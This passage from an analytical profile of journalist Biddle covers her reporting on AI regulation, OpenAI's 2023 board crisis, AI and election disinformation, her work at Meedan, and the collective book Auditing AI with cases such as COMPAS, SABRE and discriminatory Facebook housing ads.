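### Safety tests or bans

A few months later Biddle turned to what governments should do. On 30 October 2023 President Biden issued an executive order on AI, and two days later Britain opened a summit on AI safety. CJR, an American journalism review, called it a big week for AI regulation, "or at least, the idea of it".

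Biddle's *Will a new regulation on AI help tame the machine?* opens with Randal Reid, a 29-year-old Black man whom police near Atlanta arrested for a robbery in Louisiana, a state he had never visited. He spent six days in jail. His lawyers found signs that facial recognition software had wrongly matched him to the suspect. The sheriff's office that ordered the arrest had a contract with Clearview AI, whose customers can search billions of photos taken from the internet. Biddle added that in nearly all the known American cases of this kind, the person police misidentified was Black.

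The order required some companies to "red team" their products, which means having experts try to misuse or break them, and to share the results with the government. Biddle thought this could in theory stop tools like Clearview's, and called the order a possible "game changer" if the government carried it out well. This was too hopeful, because the reporting requirement was aimed at developers of the most powerful general-purpose models and would not normally have applied to a facial recognition company.

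She also worried that the order was more a roadmap than a set of hard limits. Albert Fox Cahn of the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, a New York advocacy group, told her that a growing number of companies sold audits to the highest bidder and approved nearly anything. He called the result "regulatory theater". This is a serious objection to relying on tests, which Biddle would have to consider again as a co-author of *Auditing AI*. It applies most strongly when a company can choose the auditor and pays for the audit.

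Biddle preferred banning some uses of AI altogether, as the EU was planning to do. Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, a research group, gave her the example of biometric surveillance in public places. Biddle wrote that it would soon be "flat-out illegal" in the EU.

President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, and the EU's bans took effect on 2 February. They prohibit companies from building facial recognition databases by collecting images indiscriminately from the internet, as Clearview did. The ban on police use of live facial recognition in public is narrower than Biddle expected, because it allows exceptions such as finding a missing person or preventing a terrorist attack. Still, the comparison supports her preference for legislation, since a new president could cancel the American order on his own.

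### OpenAI's board

In November 2023 OpenAI's board fired Altman, and within a week he was back. Biddle responded at the end of the month with *For OpenAI's CEO, the rules don't apply*. She pointed out that under OpenAI's unusual structure, the board's duty was to humanity as a whole and not to investors. Other journalists had called the dismissal a failed coup, but she wrote that the directors "did their job" because they thought Altman was not meeting his obligations. She argued that the rules stopped applying to him once staff threatened to leave and powerful people intervened.

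She was right that boards ordinarily have the power to remove a chief executive, but less reliable on why the directors used it. She described a consensus that they had acted because Altman was building risky technology in pursuit of large profits. The board's stated reason was that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Their complaint was mainly about honesty, even when the incidents concerned safety. A later account, *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, gives several examples. Altman told the board that a joint safety committee with Microsoft had approved three changes to the GPT-4 model, but a director, Helen Toner, later learned that it had approved only one. He also failed to mention that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the committee's approval.

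Biddle also saw a pattern of technology companies pushing out women who raised concerns. Toner and another director, Tasha McCauley, lost their seats on OpenAI's board, and Biddle compared them with Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, AI ethics researchers whom Google had dismissed. She conceded that she did not know exactly what had happened at OpenAI. The case fits her pattern only partly, because the co-founder Ilya Sutskever, who had also helped to remove Altman, lost his seat too. Adam D'Angelo was the only director to stay, according to Fortune (2023). The new directors were Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary, and Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce.

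Taylor had been on Twitter's board when it made Elon Musk go through with buying the company. Biddle thought the sale was good for investors and terrible for the people who relied on Twitter for news and help in emergencies. She feared that OpenAI would also come to put its investors first, and did not expect the new board to prevent it. She and Maréchal had criticized the business model of social media companies for similar reasons in an earlier report.

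Biddle's prediction has come at least partly true. OpenAI appointed three women to its board in March 2024 and gave Altman a seat too. In October 2025 it completed a restructuring that gave its nonprofit foundation a stake in the business. The foundation will receive more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years. Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History* that the nonprofit had lost much of what belonged to it. According to Olson (2026), in *OpenAI Has the Person to Curb Its Wild Spending*, a nonprofit board still controls the company, but the board's members are pressing harder for returns to investors.

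### Repeating the mistakes of social media

In December 2023 Biddle asked what would become of digital rights as public attention moved from social media to AI. She argued in *Black box AI and the death of the digital public square* that people on social media had behaved as though they had rights, protesting against censorship and harassment, and that companies sometimes gave way. Users could learn very little about how products such as ChatGPT worked, and she saw no sign of them uniting to demand changes.

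The contrast is too sharp. Biddle herself had found in 2021 that all the large platforms were vague about how their algorithms worked, yet users had campaigned against them. In August 2025, complaints from ChatGPT users led OpenAI to restore an older model within days of withdrawing it. But those users were asking for a product they liked. Someone whom an AI system has wrongly refused a benefit may not know that others have the same problem, which makes collective protest much harder.

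In *How AI is supercharging political disinformation ops*, from October 2023, Biddle described an audio clip that spread on Facebook two days before Slovakia's election, in which the opposition leader Michal Šimečka appeared to discuss buying votes. He called it a fake, and fact-checkers found signs of manipulation with AI. He could do little to respond because the law restricted what politicians and the media could say about the election in its last 48 hours. His party lost, but Biddle did not claim that the clip was the reason.

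In *When AI brings 'ugly things' to democracy*, published the week of Indonesia's February 2024 election, she examined the role of AI companies. Prabowo Subianto, a former general whom critics accuse of human rights abuses, won the presidency. His campaign had used the image generator Midjourney to create a cuddly cartoon version of him. Campaign workers told Reuters they had also used OpenAI's products to write speeches and plan local strategy. Both companies prohibited using their tools for political campaigns.

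OpenAI told Reuters that it was investigating. In the United States, it had suspended the developer of a chatbot for the presidential candidate Dean Phillips only after *The Washington Post* reported on the chatbot. When Biddle asked OpenAI what it did besides respond to journalists, a spokesperson said that it used automated systems and human review to find violations. She concluded that the company was taking the same approach as Facebook and YouTube, neither of which had prevented serious abuses worldwide.

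Glenn Ellingson, a former Meta engineer, explained to her that this approach fails because a global company lacks the resources to understand every small country and local election well, so it catches the big problems and misses others. Facebook's worst failures had come in places such as Myanmar and Ethiopia, where military and political leaders used it while committing war crimes.

Two cases are not enough to show how well OpenAI enforced its rules, since violations it stopped quietly would not have made the news. A cartoon of a candidate is also much less harmful than incitement to violence, and it misleads voters less than a forged recording does. The argument about geography is stronger, because the difficulty Ellingson described applies to any company that sells one product everywhere. Jalli and Wihardja later treated Indonesia as a warning in *Election Integrity in the Age of Artificial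 Intelligence* and called for rules on AI-generated political content at every stage, from production to distribution.

In *How tech design is always political*, published on 29 February 2024, Biddle wrote about who designs technology products. Dragana Kaurin, an anthropologist who fled Sarajevo as a child, told her that Facebook's "People You May Know" feature had once suggested her first-grade teacher as a friend. The teacher had separated the class by ethnicity before the war and was rumoured to have later shot at civilians. The feature has also suggested stalkers to the women they stalked. Kaurin blamed a design process with little input from outside Silicon Valley, and expected AI companies to make the same mistake on a larger scale. A Lawfare essay makes a similar comparison between AI and social media.

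Schneier and others have proposed "public AI", models built by governments as a counterweight to those of private companies. Biddle put the idea to Kaurin and her colleague Chido Musodza, who was in Zimbabwe. Musodza said that some national broadcasters in southern Africa favour the government in power, and that a state's AI would probably do the same. There was already some evidence for this. When researchers asked Singapore's state-backed model about the Indonesian dictator Suharto, its answer focused on his achievements, whereas answers from Meta's and OpenAI's models described his human rights record.

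This is a good reason to doubt that a public model would be neutral, but it does not rule out Schneier's proposal, because a public model could still offer an alternative to the commercial ones. Biddle and the two researchers also considered a third option, not using AI. That may work for someone choosing a chatbot, but Cigna's customers had no say in whether their insurer used an algorithm.

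## Meedan and the book Auditing AI, 2024 to 2026

Biddle leads editorial and technology policy work at Meedan, a nonprofit that makes open-source software and runs programmes for newsrooms and civil society groups. Meedan's *Our team* page still listed her in July 2026. She probably joined after February 2024, the date of her last known article for Coda Story, but neither the team page nor her agor.app biography gives a start date. None of her published biographies lists a job at Rest of World, a technology news outlet.

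Meedan works on election integrity, online harm and fairer access to technology, and has its own research team. Its staff run programmes in Latin America, the Asia-Pacific region, North Africa and Western Asia. One of its tools, Check, helps fact-checkers handle questions from the public.

In 2025 Meedan announced an AI tool in its monthly newsletter, the Checklist. It was worried that commercial AI products steer people towards centralised information that often lacks local knowledge. With the tool, a newsroom could organise its own reporting, public records and trusted community sources, then run a chatbot that draws on them. The chatbot would answer readers' questions briefly, ask them for tips and direct them to full articles. A grant from Press Forward, an American initiative to support local news, paid for trials with Epicenter NYC and Deep South Today, a network of newsrooms in Mississippi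 and New Orleans. Suwali, a chatbot for public interest organisations, probably grew out of this work. Meedan launched it in 2026 alongside the Skoll World Forum in Oxford, according to Reletter's *The Checklist*.

The concern about local knowledge in Meedan's announcement resembles what Biddle wrote about AI at Coda, but the announcement has no byline, so it is not evidence of her own views. No signed article by her for Meedan has been found. Limiting a chatbot to trusted sources should make it more accurate, though a language model can still produce errors from a good source. A newsroom would have to test how often this happens, and *Auditing AI* is a guide to such tests.

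### Eleven authors in Princeton

The University of Michigan's ESC Center, which studies ethics and computing, commissioned the book, according to the center's *Auditing AI Book Released*. Christian Sandvig, a Michigan professor who studies algorithms, brought the authors together, as his co-author Matias recalls in *Book*. Sandvig spent the 2023–24 academic year as a visiting professor at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, where he, Lisa Nakamura and the sociologist Alondra Nelson led a year of seminars on platforms at the School of Social Science.

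The eleven met in 2024 at Marquand House in Princeton and called themselves the Marquand House Collective. Most are computer scientists or social scientists. Esha Bhandari is a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union, and Biddle is the group's journalist. According to the author note for *Auditing AI*, members of the group coined the term "algorithm audit" in 2014. MIT Press published *Auditing AI* (Marquand House Collective, 2026) on 21 April 2026 and made it free to read online. The funders included the MacArthur Foundation and a technology ethics lab that the University of Notre Dame runs with IBM.

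The collective signed the book as a group and lists its members alphabetically, so there is no basis for crediting Biddle with any particular passage or argument.

### What an AI audit is

The collective defines an AI audit as a thorough, methodical test of the "core claims, expectations, or standards pertaining to an AI system", a definition that Diakopoulos (2026) quotes in *Auditing AI Behavior*. The standard might be a law against discrimination, an ethical principle or a company's own claim about accuracy. An auditor tests what a system does, whereas Ranking Digital Rights had scored companies mainly on what they published.

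The method dates from the 1960s, when social scientists began testing whether American employers and lenders obeyed new civil rights laws, according to Penn Engineering's *Opening AI’s Black Box* (2026), an interview with the co-author Danaé Metaxa. In a typical test, two people with similar qualifications but different skin colour apply for the same job. An AI auditor similarly gives a system many inputs, compares the outputs and infers how it treats different people, without needing to see the code.

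One of the book's examples is SABRE, a reservation system that American Airlines developed for travel agents in 1960. Rival airlines noticed that their flights were often missing from the search results, and they collected data to prove it. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which then regulated US airlines, opened an investigation in 1983. Robert Crandall, the president of American Airlines, admitted the bias. He testified that favouring his own flights was "the competitive raison d'etre for having created the system", according to Cathy Davidson's HASTAC review, *Auditing AI*. The board later banned "display bias" in such systems. SABRE had worked as American Airlines intended, so a test for malfunctions would not have found the bias.

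### The COMPAS audit

The book also covers COMPAS, software that scores how likely an arrested person is to commit another crime. Some American judges consult the score when setting bail or sentences. Guillaud (2026) explains in *Auditer l’IA*, a French review of the book, that the collective presents ProPublica's 2016 investigation of COMPAS as an exemplary audit.

ProPublica's reporters obtained the scores of people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. They then searched public records to see who faced new charges within two years, which they counted as reoffending. A medium or high score counted as a prediction that the person would reoffend. These were their main results:

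| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Did not reoffend | 1,795 | 1,488 |
| Of these, rated medium or high risk | 805 (45%) | 349 (23%) |
| Reoffended | 1,901 | 966 |
| Of these, rated low risk | 532 (28%) | 461 (48%) |
| All rated medium or high risk | 2,174 | 854 |
| Of these, reoffended | 1,369 (63%) | 505 (59%) |

COMPAS wrongly rated Black defendants as dangerous almost twice as often as white ones. It also gave low scores to nearly half of the white defendants who went on to reoffend. Northpointe, the company that sold the software, answered that a given score meant about the same thing regardless of the defendant's race. The last row of the table largely supports this, since 63% and 59% are fairly close.

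Both sides' figures were correct. In these records, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. When two groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect score that is equally reliable for both must make at least one kind of mistake more often in one group than in the other. The audit's result therefore depends on which standard the auditor chooses.

ProPublica's standard seems better for decisions about jail. Someone whom the software wrongly rates as dangerous may lose their freedom, even if the score is reliable on average. New charges are also an imperfect measure of crime, because police watch some neighbourhoods more closely than others.

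Many researchers went on to study COMPAS, including its data and its influence on judges, but courts kept using it. In July 2016 Wisconsin's highest court allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores in sentencing if they also received written warnings about the software's limits.

### What happens after an audit

Diakopoulos points out that an audit produces information that other people must understand and use. A company can use it to improve a product, a regulator to enforce a rule, and a member of the public to contest a decision. The collective also wants audits to help leaders decide when not to use an AI system. The chapters on what to do after an audit and on "a healthy audit ecosystem" fill 60 of the book's 160 pages of main text, according to the table of contents in Obálky knih, a Czech book database.

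The book's account of Facebook shows how long this can take. In 2016 ProPublica reporters bought a housing advertisement on Facebook and used the site's menus to exclude Black, Hispanic and Asian American users. Facebook approved it within 15 minutes, although American law forbids racial discrimination in housing advertisements. The company repeatedly said it had solved the problem, but journalists and researchers found new evidence of discrimination each time they tested the system.

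The US Justice Department settled with Meta in 2022. The company paid about $115,000, removed a feature that had contributed to the problem and accepted regular independent audits. The settlement fits Biddle's complaint a year earlier that Facebook looked into the problem only after lawsuits.

The collective believes such cases show that audits can make systems fairer and serve democracy. Guillaud draws nearly the opposite conclusion, that audits are difficult, slow and merely the least bad option available, and that companies that fail them suffer very little. The fine was trivial for Meta, but it was the maximum that the Fair Housing Act allowed. The weakness was in the penalties Congress had set, which better audits would not have changed. Having to change the system and submit to outside checks probably mattered more than the money.

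### Working without the company's help

AI auditors usually work from outside a company, without its consent or cooperation, whereas a company under a financial audit has to hand over its records. Metaxa told Penn Engineering that companies have become less willing to share data with researchers, even as more people use their products.

Outsiders can still learn a lot. In a study presented in 2026, separate from the book, Metaxa's group compiled the abortion laws of every US state and compared them with thousands of chatbot answers. On average, about 78% of the answers were accurate. Accuracy was 99% for Vermont but 44% for North Dakota, and it was generally much lower in states with more restrictions, so the people who most needed to know the law were the most likely to get a wrong answer. The group also estimated that more than 1.3 million pregnant people could be getting incorrect information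 at any given time. This estimate is weaker evidence than the accuracy rates because the group did not count how many people asked a chatbot and believed the answer.

This kind of test can show that a chatbot makes mistakes but usually not why. Auditors need deeper access to answer other questions, such as whether further training would remove a model's safeguards. Diakopoulos notes that for this it helps to have the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds.

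The collective argues that auditors can often collect good evidence without seeing inside a system, as ProPublica did with COMPAS. When auditors do need inside access, Metaxa and the other authors hope that regulators will one day make companies cooperate and provide data, as they must in a financial audit. Until then, companies largely decide which of the harder questions an outsider can investigate.

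Some of the authors had already gone to court over the right to test systems from outside. Sandvig and his co-author Karrie Karahalios were among the researchers who challenged a US anti-hacking law in 2016, and Bhandari was one of their lawyers. The law seemed to make it a crime to break a website's terms of use, for example by creating fake accounts to look for discrimination. In 2020 a federal court ruled that it did not, and the Supreme Court also read the law narrowly in 2021. Sandvig's lab at the University of Michigan says its research helped change the US definition of hacking. Auditors now have less reason to fear prosecution, but a company can still close their accounts.

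### Should the law require audits?

The collective wants AI systems to undergo "robust audits", according to the publisher's description in the Berkman Klein Center's *Auditing AI*. Metaxa hopes lawmakers will require public audits wherever organisations use AI for high-stakes decisions. People who apply for a job or a loan can rarely test the software themselves, and a company has little reason to publish an embarrassing result unless it has to.

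An early test of the idea is New York City's Local Law 144, which since 2023 has required employers that use certain AI tools in hiring to publish audit reports. Metaxa considers the law a start but says it has many limitations. Matias and other researchers checked the websites of 391 employers and found only 18 reports. Under the law, employers largely decide for themselves whether their tools are covered, so the researchers could not tell how many of the employers without reports had broken it.

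Compulsory audits may also reassure the public without protecting it. According to *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2023), a survey of the field, claims that a system has been audited are hard to verify without common standards and may even make harm worse. Biddle had reported a similar warning in her Coda newsletter.

*Auditing AI* addresses this risk when it discusses independence and what makes an audit strong. A strong audit clearly states the questions it covered, the thresholds it used and the limits of its data. These rules would make a careless audit easier to spot, but they would not stop a company from hiring a lenient auditor unless the law also controlled who chooses and pays the auditor.

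Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026) warn in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* that an audit may certify an unfair policy if it begins after an organisation has given a system the wrong goal. They cite an algorithm that American health systems used to pick patients for extra care. It predicted how much each patient would cost, but hospitals and insurers had historically spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. Researchers calculated in 2019 that a measure closer to medical need would have raised the share of selected patients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%.

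Those researchers found the flaw by auditing the algorithm, so audits can expose a bad goal. The book opens with a similar case, a formula called LYFT (Life Years from Transplant) for deciding which patients should get donated kidneys first. Tests of the formula revealed differences by age, gender, geography and race, and led to an argument about who deserves a chance to live longer. But Ragnedda and Ruiu are right about many of the audits that laws now require. New York's rules, for example, require auditors to compare how often a hiring tool selects people of each sex and race, but not to check whether it measures the ability to do the job.

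### Reception

The warmest review came from Davidson, who was writing her own book about AI. She called *Auditing AI* "just about the most practical, useful, usable book" she had seen on controlling the technology. She liked that it takes time over definitions and examples and treats AI as neither a saviour nor a catastrophe. She also took it as a reply to Sam Altman, whom she accused of making AI seem beyond anyone's control. Biddle had made much the same complaint about Altman in 2023, but the idea that the book replies to him is Davidson's.

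The book also appeared in the MIT Media Lab's *Summer 2026 recommended reading from MIT* (2026). The listing is weak evidence of the book's quality, since Karahalios is a professor at the Media Lab and MIT Press is the publisher. Diakopoulos's use of the definition is a better sign that people in the field find the book useful.

Guillaud was more reserved. He found the book short, clear and educational, but expected it to frustrate readers who already knew the subject, because it is meant for newcomers. He was more concerned that audits have become the main way of regulating AI everywhere and could lose their effect if governments rely on them alone.
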